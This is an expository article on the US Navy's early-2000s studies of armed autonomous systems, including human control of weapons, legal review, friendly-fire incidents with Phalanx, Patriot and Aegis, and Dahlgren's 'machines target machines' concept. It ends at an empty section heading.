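# US Navy Tests of Autonomous Robots and the Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems

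## The Navy's early studies and the terms for human control of weapons

From about 2000, the United States Navy studied how to use unmanned systems (vehicles with no crew aboard) in combat and how much of an attack they could carry out on their own. The work included committee reports, legal briefings, and trials of boats, an aircraft and a ship that steered themselves. Engineers at the Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed letting machines attack weapons on their own but leaving decisions about attacking people to humans.

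Remote control was already well established by then. The Naval Research Laboratory's *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* (2011) begins in 1923 with the "electric dog", a three-wheeled cart that travelled the laboratory's driveways under remote control. A year later a pilotless float plane, controlled from the ground, took off from the Potomac River, flew a triangular course and landed. Vehicles that followed their own programme came much later. In 1979 the laboratory built a submersible that navigated by an onboard computer. In 2000 its researchers flew a Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, with a sensor that automatically distinguished man-made objects from natural background in real time. The Navy thus had machines that could steer themselves and others that could find possible targets before it seriously studied arming either kind.

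The Naval Surface Warfare Center does engineering for the Navy's ships and their weapons. Its division at Dahlgren, a laboratory with a test range on the Potomac, also ran the Coastal Systems Station in Panama City, Florida, in 2000. The Office of Naval Research, which includes the Naval Research Laboratory, funds science and technology for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Much of the work it sponsors doesn't involve firing weapons. Its *Unmanned Warrior* describes an exercise with "non-weaponized" vehicles that survey the sea, look for submarines and clear mines. The Naval Research Advisory Committee, whose panel on unmanned vehicles is discussed below, advised the Navy's leaders on research.

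### What a concept of operations is

American officers and engineers use "concept of operations" for two different documents (Edson and Frittman, 2010, *Illustrating the Concept of Operations (CONOPs) Continuum*). A commander's concept of operations sets out what a force will do in a campaign or battle and with what resources; Marine Corps University's *7-29 CONOPS* teaches it as one paragraph of a written order. The engineers' version describes a proposed system from the user's point of view, including who operates it, for what purpose and under what conditions. Dahlgren's proposal was the engineers' kind, because it concerned a type of machine.

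The concept of operations for an armed robot boat that guards a harbour might have one sailor ashore watch four boats and approve every shot. A requirement turns part of that idea into something a builder must deliver, such as a camera that shows the sailor a readable hull number at a given distance. A policy sets out what the defence department permits commanders and programme managers to do, whoever designed the boat. A test report records what the boat did on a particular day. Confusing these documents leads to wrong conclusions, since a concept can call for careful human approval that no builder ever provided for, and a successful test of a boat's steering doesn't show how the Navy meant to use its gun.

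A concept of operations should come first, and the requirements should follow from it. Edson and Frittman found that programmes often did not follow this order. They cite a 2008 survey, with 108 responses from 18 companies, in which a third of the programmes had no concept of operations and 18 per cent of respondents had worked on programmes that finished the concept only after the requirements. Some teams wrote one merely to pass an approval milestone. A concept of operations is therefore rather weak evidence of what anybody built, though it is good evidence of what its writers intended.

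### Steering, shooting and the human's place

NSWC Dahlgren Division's *'Realm of the Possible' Revealed by Multi-Mission Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2018) describes how an unmanned boat crossed the Potomac by itself at Dahlgren's test range in April 2018, while a row of guns and missile systems was on display nearby. According to the version on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the weapons were to be fitted in the boat's mission bay as a plug-in module with targeting sensors, a gun and a missile launcher.

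A boat's ability to navigate on its own is independent of its ability to use a gun on its own. Crossing a river requires software that can hold a course and avoid other vessels, while using the gun requires a person or a system to identify those vessels and judge whether attacking them is lawful. The boat could navigate alone but fire only when a sailor ashore approves, or a sailor could steer it remotely while the gun chose its own targets. Steering also falls under separate rules, the international collision regulations or "rules of the road" at sea, which *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* (Canning and Dabringer, 2010) explicitly sets aside to discuss weapons alone. When a Navy announcement describes a boat as "autonomous", the word may refer only to navigation.

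An attack can be divided into five steps, and software can take over some without the others. Suppose the boat is guarding an anchored warship at night and a motorboat speeds towards it. Radar or a camera must detect the motorboat among the waves. The motorboat must then be identified, since its driver may be an attacker, a fisherman or a drunk. Somebody must decide whether to attack and with which weapon, the gun fires, and somebody must assess the result and either stop or shoot again. These five steps are enough to show which parts of an attack a person controls, but military lists are longer. In his 2006 briefing *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, John Canning, an engineer at Dahlgren, divided the work of one shipboard gun into nine functions, from search and detection through threat evaluation and tracking to kill assessment and cease-fire.

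| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software or a person finds the object | Software finds it while a person watches | Software finds it |
| Identify | Software may suggest what it is; a person confirms | Software classifies it; a person can overrule | Software classifies it |
| Decide | A person approves this attack | Software chooses to attack; a person can forbid it | Software chooses to attack |
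| Fire | The weapon cannot fire before approval | The weapon fires unless the person stops it | The weapon fires, and nobody can intervene in time |
| Assess | A person must approve any further shot | Software may fire again unless the person stops it | Software may fire again |

The columns differ most at the decision and the shot. If the operator doesn't respond, whether because of distraction or a broken radio link, a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire, while one with a person on the loop does. Canning's briefing quotes the example of a missile flying at five times the speed of sound, which covers about a mile every second. If a radar detects it fifty miles away, the crew have less than a minute for all five steps, and a person nominally on the loop may have no real chance to object.

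A sailor who confirms a target on a screen relies on what the sensors and software show, so if the software has labelled a fishing boat as an attacker, the sailor may approve the mistake. When a weapon runs with humans "out of the loop", a person still affects the outcome by choosing when and where to switch it on. The defence department did not write official definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons until 2012. Engineers in the early 2000s mostly spoke of loops, and Canning described the practice at the time as a requirement to keep an operator in the "weapons release" loop to avoid killing someone by accident.

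### The law and the legal review of weapons

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, sets international rules on whom and what forces may attack, and how. Forces may direct attacks only at military objectives, which include enemy fighters and their equipment, and never at civilians as such. An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Target discrimination means telling lawful targets from people and things that forces may not attack.

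On 31 July 2023 the defence department changed its Law of War Manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates a military objective. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change was well-intended but could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Under this presumption, the boat in the harbour would count as civilian if the sensors revealed nothing about it. The engineers of the early 2000s had no rule this explicit in the department's manual.

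Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when they may start or continue a fight. Commanders base them on political and military aims as well as the law, so they are often stricter than the law. When a crisis is near, a navy might order its crews not to fire on an approaching boat until it shoots, even in circumstances where the law would let them fire sooner. Commanders can change these orders from one operation to the next, and an armed machine would have to follow the new version.

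A weapon also has to pass a legal review before the forces acquire it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that it is one of the few rules in the law of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. In answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) traced that policy to a 1974 instruction. Army lawyers had already given an opinion on armour-piercing ammunition during the First World War.

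The reviewing lawyer asks three questions, which Canning's briefing lists as follows:

- Does the weapon cause suffering that is needless, or out of proportion to the military advantage?
- Can its users control it well enough to direct it at a lawful target?
- Does a treaty or a domestic law specifically prohibit it?

Severe injury alone does not make a weapon unlawful, and the lawyer judges the intended use, because soldiers can use any lawful weapon illegally.

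Canning identified target discrimination as the critical issue for armed autonomous systems. In the briefing, he interprets the question about control as whether the weapon "can discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets". That test is too strict for ordinary weapons, since a rifle cannot distinguish between targets but passes review because a soldier can aim it. Under the department's narrower 2017 wording, the question is whether a weapon is "inherently indiscriminate". But when software does the aiming, the review has to cover the judgement a soldier would otherwise make, so Canning's question becomes the natural one to ask.

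Navy lawyers use the concept of operations when they review whether a weapon is legal. Under a 2011 Navy instruction, the command that wants a review must send them a memorandum on how the weapon works, how many people it needs and how accurate it is compared with weapons that have already passed. The memorandum should include details from the final approved concept of operations, describing exactly how forces will use the weapon. If the concept says that a sailor will approve each shot, the lawyer reviews the weapon on that basis, and a later decision to let the software fire alone would change what the lawyer had assessed.

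The same instruction excludes ships and aircraft from its definition of a weapon but includes the components a weapon needs to operate. On that reading, the weapons review would not cover a robot boat's hull and navigation, but it would cover the gun and probably its targeting software. The review has other limits. The lawyer gives an opinion and cannot alone attach conditions such as rules of engagement, and the department generally keeps the opinions confidential. Whether a particular attack is lawful may also depend on facts that nobody knows until the day of the attack.

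### The studies of 2000 to 2003

The Navy's early interest was largely in sparing people dangerous work. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Unmanned Vehicles (UV) In Mine Countermeasures* (2000) gave first priority to very shallow water and the surf zone, where human mine-clearers are most vulnerable, and called for an integrated concept of operations for the new vehicles.

In the same year the Coastal Systems Station began a wider study of how unmanned systems could add to the fleet. Summey and four colleagues reported on it in June 2001. Canning summarised the result in the introduction to a 2005 Dahlgren report on arming unmanned vehicles, which Grey Havoc, a member of an aviation forum, later reposted. Summey's team saw a coherent framework for unmanned systems across the main naval missions and thought that whether the Navy could afford them would depend on standard, interchangeable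 parts. They mentioned weapons but gave no detail.

A panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee made a fuller study between June 2002 and March 2003. Its thirteen members heard 38 briefings, visited seven commands and split into groups for air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles. In *Roles of Unmanned Vehicles* (Bachkosky, Begley and colleagues, 2003), the panel counted more than 120 types of unmanned aircraft but just over ten types of surface craft, for which the Navy had no master plan. It thought robot boats would be useful soonest for guarding ports and anchored ships, and suggested that a ten-foot boat called Owl could do this under remote control or by following its own programme.

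The panel called the combat potential of unmanned vehicles "virtually unlimited", but this was the judgement of experienced people, not a measurement. Its ratings were qualitative, and it reported finding no formal quantitative analysis to justify the Navy's investments. The panel expected a high payoff from ground robots that shoot autonomously, above all in cities and against snipers. It also expected them to cost more than any other ground system, because they need sharp sensors, dependable command links and "an extremely reliable on board logic system". The panel thought more autonomy would make all these vehicles more valuable, within limits set by the rules of engagement.

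They gave less detail on how a machine would recognise a lawful target. Their technical appendix treats automatic target recognition as a matter of separating the target from background clutter, which radar engineers call discrimination. Lawyers use the word for the harder task of distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones. Software may separate a truck perfectly from the trees behind it but be unable to determine whether the truck carries soldiers or refugees.

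One of the panel's five conclusions was that "cultural and policy obstacles exist". The cultural obstacles were partly about trust in machines and partly about careers, since officers feared displacement and their rank depended on how many humans, not machines, they commanded. The policy obstacles included rules of engagement, permission to fly among manned aircraft, and a fear that autonomous vehicles would go "out of control" and become accident liabilities. Canning's 2005 introduction restated this as a fear of unintended casualties and collateral damage, and gave it as the reason for a general reluctance to arm unmanned vehicles. The panel's passage is about autonomous operation in general, so the more specific link to weapons seems to be Canning's.

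Canning wrote that the reluctance had by then weakened "to some degree" after Predators armed with Hellfire missiles made successful attacks in Afghanistan and Yemen. Those attacks showed that an uncrewed aircraft could carry a weapon and hit a target with it. They did not test autonomous firing, because the armed unmanned systems of the period kept a remote operator in the loop, especially for the use of weapons, as Canning and Dabringer wrote in 2010. Canning told NAVSEA, the Navy command to which Dahlgren belongs, that he had been pursuing "the autonomous use of weapons" since late 2002.

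## Automatic weapons the Navy already used, and how they failed

When Canning proposed letting machines attack weapons on their own, American forces had already had weapons that did something similar for more than twenty years. His 2006 briefing lists five under the heading "Legal Precedence Established": the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, the CAPTOR mine, the "Auto-Special" mode of the Aegis air-defence system, the Phalanx gun and the Army's Patriot missile. The slide cites no legal opinion on any of them, so the precedent is only that the forces bought these weapons under a policy of legal review and kept using them.

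### What the five weapons do without a person

The anti-ship Tomahawk, in service from 1983 to about 1992, could hit ships beyond the horizon. A crew launched it towards the place where they expected the enemy to be. Some distance from there, it began to weave across the sea in search of a target. A passive receiver picked up enemy radar signals, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship. The crew chose the intended target and the area, but the missile's software picked the ship it would hit.

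CAPTOR, which the Navy used from 1979 to 2000, was a mine with a torpedo inside. Canning calls it a "mousetrap that chases the mouse". It ignored surface ships, but when it detected a submarine by its sound, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the submarine's noise. The people who laid the mine decided only which waters to close to submarines. Canning describes no way to call off either the missile or the mine once it had started.

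Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot are mainly defensive. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Its crew can enter a "doctrine", meaning a set of conditions, and under the Auto-Special doctrine the system handles an air attack "hands-off", from first detecting the target to checking whether it is destroyed and deciding whether to fire again. Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, which shoots at missiles and aircraft that get past a ship's other defences. Patriot protects places on land. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons, and the system sends friendly aircraft a coded demand to identify themselves, as MIT Technology Review described. It can also run without human intervention. Canning cites the website HowStuffWorks for this last point, which is a weak source for a legal precedent, although the fact is undisputed.

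| Weapon | What sets it going | What it senses | What it does alone | What people settle beforehand | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | A crew launches it | Enemy radar signals and echoes of its own radar | Searches, picks a ship and attacks | The intended target and where to search | Nobody, on Canning's account |
| CAPTOR mine | The sound of a submarine | Underwater sound | Separates submarines from surface ships and releases a torpedo | Where and when to lay it | Nobody, on Canning's account |
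| Aegis in Auto-Special | An aircraft or missile that meets the set conditions | Mainly radar echoes | Everything from detection to a second shot | The conditions, and when they apply | The captain and crew, if they have time |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | An apparent attacker at short range | Radar echoes | Tracks, fires, checks the result and ceases fire | Whether to switch on automatic mode | The crew, within seconds |
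| Patriot in automatic mode | An object that the software classifies as an attacker | Radar echoes and identification replies | Classifies and launches | The mode and the rules for classifying | The battery's operators, if they have time |

The Tomahawk raises the hardest question about target discrimination. The Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, which Canning quotes, permits missiles that fly beyond the horizon only if their sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, are "sufficient to ensure effective target discrimination". To use invented numbers, a missile flying 400 kilometres at 250 metres a second would take almost 27 minutes, during which a ship moving at 15 metres a second could travel 24 kilometres in any direction. The missile might then have to search some 1,800 square kilometres of sea, which may hold merchant ships as well as the enemy. Its receiver could help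 by recognising a warship's radar, but the warship can switch its radar off. Canning's briefing reports no accident with this missile. On another slide, Canning asks how one tells a cruise ship from a warship, but the Tomahawk slide gives no accuracy figure that would answer that question.

### Why people approve the attack in advance

The argument for automatic defence is that a ship has little time to stop a missile. In an illustrative example, a missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and a ship's radar first detects it at 25 kilometres. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds (25,000 ÷ 300). A gun that is effective only over the last 2 kilometres has about 7 seconds to hit it.

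The captain has less than the full 83 seconds to decide whether to fire, because the ship's interceptor needs time to reach the attacker. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the attacker at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The interceptor needs almost 6 seconds to get there, so it must leave within about 61 seconds of the first detection. If the crew also wants 10 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed before firing a second, the first must leave by about 40 seconds. The crew must detect and identify the attacker and decide whether to fire within those 40 seconds, and would have to deal with any second attacker in the same time.

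The gun has too little time for an operator to approve each attack separately. An early Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. An operator who took 3 of the 7 available seconds to look at the screen and press a button would give up 150 rounds.

Nobody can judge a particular missile in that time, but a captain can decide hours earlier what kind of object the ship will shoot at, such as anything fast and low that flies towards it from a hostile coast. The captain approves the firing in advance by setting this rule and switching the system on. This is still a real decision, but it applies to any object that fits the rule, including ones the captain never thought of.

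Captains made decisions of this kind long before they had computers. In the Second World War, many gave their gun crews standing orders to fire at aircraft as soon as they came in range, because waiting to identify them could be disastrous (Orloff, 1999, *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces*).

Failing to set the switch can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles fired from about 12 miles away, killing 37 sailors. At the speed in the example, the missiles would have taken about a minute to arrive. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported that the first warning apparently came from a lookout, seconds before impact. The newspaper's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quoted an unnamed source who said Phalanx would have worked "if they had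 flipped the switch to automatic". The same source said the gun might not have been fully functional in all modes, so the switch may not have been the whole explanation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired on a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three airmen, according to the U.S. Army. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined how this happened. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also defend themselves against missiles that home on a radar's signal. They classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile.

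The batteries did well at their main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not state whether an operator approved either launch. Whether one did may matter less than it seems, because an operator who has learned to trust the software's classification will usually approve the launch.

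The board thought this way of working suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. Hypothetical error rates show why this ratio matters. If the software recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. In an attack by 500 missiles with 500 friendly flights in the air, the same software, with the same error rates, would be wrong about once in a thousand alarms.

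The actual error rate was far lower, at two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. But the batteries had few real missiles to shoot at, so two mistakes made up a large share of their engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets, and called the rate unacceptable.

Other safeguards also failed. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Links with other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operators were also poorly prepared to notice a mistake. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their skill at tracking aircraft had atrophied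 because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years.

The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. It also recommended repairing the identification system and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. An extra approval button would have achieved little without such changes. People can make the same mistake without an automatic launcher. In a third incident of the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, though nobody was hurt.

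### Accidents with the Phalanx gun

Phalanx has hit friendly ships and aircraft in exercises and in combat, for different reasons. In October 1989, during a gunnery exercise off Virginia, projectiles or fragments from the Phalanx of the cargo ship El Paso killed an officer aboard the assault ship Iwo Jima. In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6E attack aircraft towed a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The crew were supposed to identify the aircraft and then find and shoot at the target behind it. The gun hit the aircraft instead, and both airmen ejected. The War Zone reports that the cause was human error, though officials first suspected a mechanical fault. The towed target was made to reflect radar strongly, so both it and the aircraft were good radar targets, and the exercise relied on the crew to lock the gun on to the right one.

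The clearest case of the gun firing on its own comes from the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi missile was approaching a group of ships off Kuwait when the battleship Missouri released chaff, material that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri and one went through a cabin, but no one was hurt. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* calls this a malfunction but does not explain it. Whatever the cause, the Jarrett's crew had approved automatic fire against missiles, but not against chaff or with a battleship in the line of fire.

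Requiring human approval to fire prevents some mistaken shots, but it can also prevent a shot the ship needs. In November 2013 the cruiser Chancellorsville was practising its defences off California when controllers ashore lost command of a target drone flying straight at it. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the crew ignored their weapon system's recommendation to fire, and the drone tore a three-foot hole in the ship and gave two sailors minor burns. The fleet commander found that almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" had slowed them in recognising the danger and responding to it.

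### The Vincennes: accurate data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but the captain decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

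The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force shared with civilian flights. A sailor picked up an identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The receiver's setting did not follow a moving contact automatically, and the sailor had probably left it trained on the airfield, where it may have caught another aircraft's signal. The airliner did not answer repeated warnings and kept approaching at five or six miles a minute. When the captain learned of the possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

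Then, with the contact between 15 and 12 miles away, another crewman began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after his first report of a descent. According to the recorded data, the contact was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, higher than the 11,000 feet he had estimated earlier. Three other sailors supported his report, though perhaps not independently, and investigators could not reconcile it with the data.

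In his endorsement of the inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. He criticised the displays because the captain and his assistants had to shift their attention between screens, and recommended examining a way for the large screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The computer had the correct height, and a better display might have brought it to the captain's attention.

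More automation would not clearly have helped. A rule that checked the contact's altitude could have corrected the false report that it was descending, but a rule based on course, speed and lack of response would have fit the airliner as well as a fighter.

The chairman did not think the errors had decided the outcome. The aircraft was labelled "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, and he thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way under that label. He held Iran principally responsible and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. He was judging his own country's forces, and critics may well doubt that he was right to clear the crew entirely. But if he was right about the label, much of the decision was made before the flight. After the attack on the Stark, commanders had received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait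 for an enemy to shoot first. Under those rules and that label, an unidentified aircraft was presumed hostile until shown otherwise, which is close to the reverse of the presumption of civilian status that the department adopted in 2023.

### The Gettysburg: a crew that trusted failed equipment

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed an aircraft after its two crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The ship's screens had shown the jets as "unknown", and the team in its combat information centre mistook them for enemy cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation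 on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

Automation contributed to the mistaken identification, but Aegis did not fire on its own. Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly. One sends coded questions to aircraft, like the system that had failed the Patriot batteries, and the other is Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown and that the crew wrongly believed both systems were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and that the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Under these conditions, an aircraft was likely to appear as an unknown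 track whether or not it was friendly, but the crew did not know that.

The investigators called the captain's decision to shoot "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found failures throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and does not mention equipment. Yet Navy officers told reporters that the identification fault was a software problem on many ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting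 Aegis, according to The War Zone. The summary's account is too narrow because, although the captain had a real choice and made a bad one, the ship's systems had given him an incorrect picture.

The order to cease fire also came too late. Air Force Times found that the officer responsible for the watch did not give it until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, even though a voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us". Both missiles had finished their flights well before then. People who supervise a weapon can stop it only if they recognise the mistake and get an order through before it reaches its target. The Gettysburg's crew had little practice with the rest of the group, having sailed with it on only seven of the previous 45 days.

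### Whether the precedents extend to mobile robots

Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis guard a known place, either a ship or the ground around a battery. An object flying very fast towards that place is probably an attacker, at least where there are few friendly or civilian aircraft. CAPTOR waited for one class of vessel with a distinctive sound. A robot patrolling a street or a busy harbour has far fewer such clues for identifying a threat. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, notes that forces have used automated defences under human supervision for decades, but reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Nobody can test such a system in all its possible states and surroundings. Patriot failed when only the mix of aircraft and missiles differed from what its designers had planned for, and a mobile robot would meet such differences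 every day.

The Tomahawk and CAPTOR are closer to a mobile robot, because the attack took place out of sight of the people who started it. Both had left service by the time Canning cited them. They support the claim that such weapons can be lawful, but provide little evidence of how reliably a machine would pick targets on a crowded battlefield.

The argument from reaction time also doesn't carry over easily to armed robots. A ship's crew will die if the gun waits too long, which is a strong reason to approve its fire in advance. A robot with nobody aboard can wait for an operator's decision about a parked missile launcher, even if it is destroyed in the meantime. It would need to act alone if the radio link failed, or if it were defending people against a fast attack. Canning's main argument for autonomy was that keeping an operator "welded" to each armed machine would make large numbers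 of them too expensive and too slow. That may be a good reason to want autonomy, but it is separate from the urgency that justified Phalanx. The Pentagon's 2012 directive later made its exception for defensive systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, not for armed robots in general.

Dahlgren's answer was that the precedents share a kind of target. Canning wrote that all five weapons aim at "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", and that any deaths are a secondary consequence of attacking the weapon. He based his rule that machines should target machines and people should target people on this pattern. The description fits all five weapons, but the risk to people depends on the target. Destroying an incoming missile, the arrow, kills no one on board, whereas destroying a submarine, warship or fighter, the bow, will probably kill some of the people inside.

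A weapon that aims at objects rather than people can still mistake one object for another. The Patriot batteries hit two crewed aircraft that they had classified as missiles. Dahlgren's concept would also require its robots to destroy a weapon, such as a rifle, while sparing the person holding it, which none of the five weapons ever had to do.

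## The Dahlgren concept: machines target machines, people target people

Dahlgren's engineers first wanted to build fully autonomous armed machines that "could decide for themselves when to pull the trigger", as Canning (2009) wrote in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*. This aim was broader than the rule Canning eventually proposed because it did not limit the machines to attacking equipment.

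### From the lawyers' meeting to the 2014 briefing

The engineers had already concluded that the law would probably be a major problem when they held a meeting at Dahlgren on 23 September 2003 to discuss the idea with government lawyers. They invited the international law division of the Navy's Judge Advocate General, who heads its legal service, and the general counsel's office of the Secretary of Defense. Canning later called the meeting historic, but it did not commit the Pentagon to anything. In April 2007 Stephen Trimble's *Robot Rules of War* reported that legal representatives in the Secretary's office denied any knowledge of, or interest in, Canning's proposal. Dahlgren had invited lawyers from that same office less than four years earlier, so either the idea had not become widely known there or its lawyers did not want to be associated with it.

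Canning's 2005 report on arming unmanned vehicles listed issues more than it made proposals. In the introduction, which Grey Havoc reposted, he described the subject as "largely uncharted waters" and asked readers to send him any issues he had missed. He separated the problems of arming any vehicle from those specific to uncrewed ones. Storing ammunition safely, for example, is a problem on every warship, but only an uncrewed boat can lose contact with everyone responsible for its gun. He noted that people wanted robots for "dirty, dull or dangerous" work and that each kind called for a different design. Work with hazardous materials favoured small, cheap machines made from commercial parts, which a commander could accept losing.

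In the 2006 briefing, Canning stated the rule as "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". He introduced it with a short history of destruction in war, from Dresden to the television pictures of Vietnam, and argued that needless destruction can prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to achieve. On this view, a machine that disarmed its enemies without killing them would be useful even to a commander who cared little about the law.

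In 2009 he published the idea in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, an engineering journal, under a title worded as if addressed to someone whose weapon a robot had just destroyed. On 20 August 2014 he gave the opening talk at a workshop for 175 people at Dahlgren, where he argued that developing autonomous weapons was morally advantageous. He said most defence engineers had never had to consider such questions because, for them, "a gun is a gun". The Navy's account of the day, *Unmanned Systems Experts Meet to Talk Challenges, Chaos, Opportunities* (2014), includes little else of his argument. The Pentagon had already issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012.

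In 2003 the engineers treated the law as an obstacle to a machine they already wanted. By 2006 Canning had a rule that he thought might overcome "some of the political objections and legal ramifications", and by 2014 he was presenting autonomy as a moral gain, though the 2006 briefing had already raised the possibility of disarming an enemy force without killing it. The engineers wanted autonomous weapons before they had an ethical case for them. That is a reason to examine the case closely, but it doesn't make the case wrong.

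### The cost of an operator for every robot

Canning's practical argument starts from how forces used armed robots at the time. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey 2008), a Navy-funded study, described two small tracked robots with machine guns, SWORDS and MAARS. Both could drive themselves to a location by satellite navigation, but a soldier fired the gun from a safe distance. Canning called this arrangement a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted large numbers of armed robots.

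He gave no figures, but suppose a navy wants 100 armed robots on watch day and night. With one operator per robot and eight-hour shifts, it needs 300 operators a day. If each robot needs an operator only 5 per cent of the time, an average of five operators will be busy at once, or 15 a day over three shifts. If each robot needs an operator half the time, the navy needs 150 a day. The saving therefore depends on how often the robots meet targets that the rule reserves for people, which will be rare in a fight against unmanned missile launchers and common in a city. The navy would also need more operators than these averages, because dozens of robots might need one in the same minute during an attack.

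The "performance" part of the argument concerns speed and radio links. Guetlein, an Air Force major studying at the Naval War College, wrote *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2005), which set out this part more fully than Canning did. He argued that autonomous weapons would need less radio capacity because they would not depend on a constant link to an operator. They could also cut the time between finding a target and assessing the attack from hours to minutes, and eventually to seconds. He estimated that unmanned systems cost a third as much as manned ones to buy and two thirds as much to run. Those figures compare crewed and uncrewed vehicles, so they do not show what a navy would save by also removing the remote operator.

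Guetlein expected the person in the loop to become the weakest link and commanders to eventually be forced to do without one. Canning's proposal was more cautious because it kept a person for attacks aimed at people. But he also overstated his case when he wrote that widespread use of fully autonomous armed systems would be "impossible" without his concept. A force could, for example, let one operator approve the shots of several robots, or accept a smaller fleet. The fleets were also only a forecast. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, counted just three armed SWORDS among the thousands of ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, too few for operators to be a serious expense.

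The rule that an operator must approve each shot also had a weaker basis in law than some people thought. Trimble wrote that the law of armed conflict dictates it for unmanned systems, but American forces had for decades used Phalanx, which can fire without approval, under the same law. Canning attributed the requirement to "today's paradigm of warfare", and Guetlein to the military's history and culture. If they were right, Dahlgren had to persuade commanders, lawyers and politicians that a machine could safely fire without an operator's approval, but it did not need to change the law.

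### The target table

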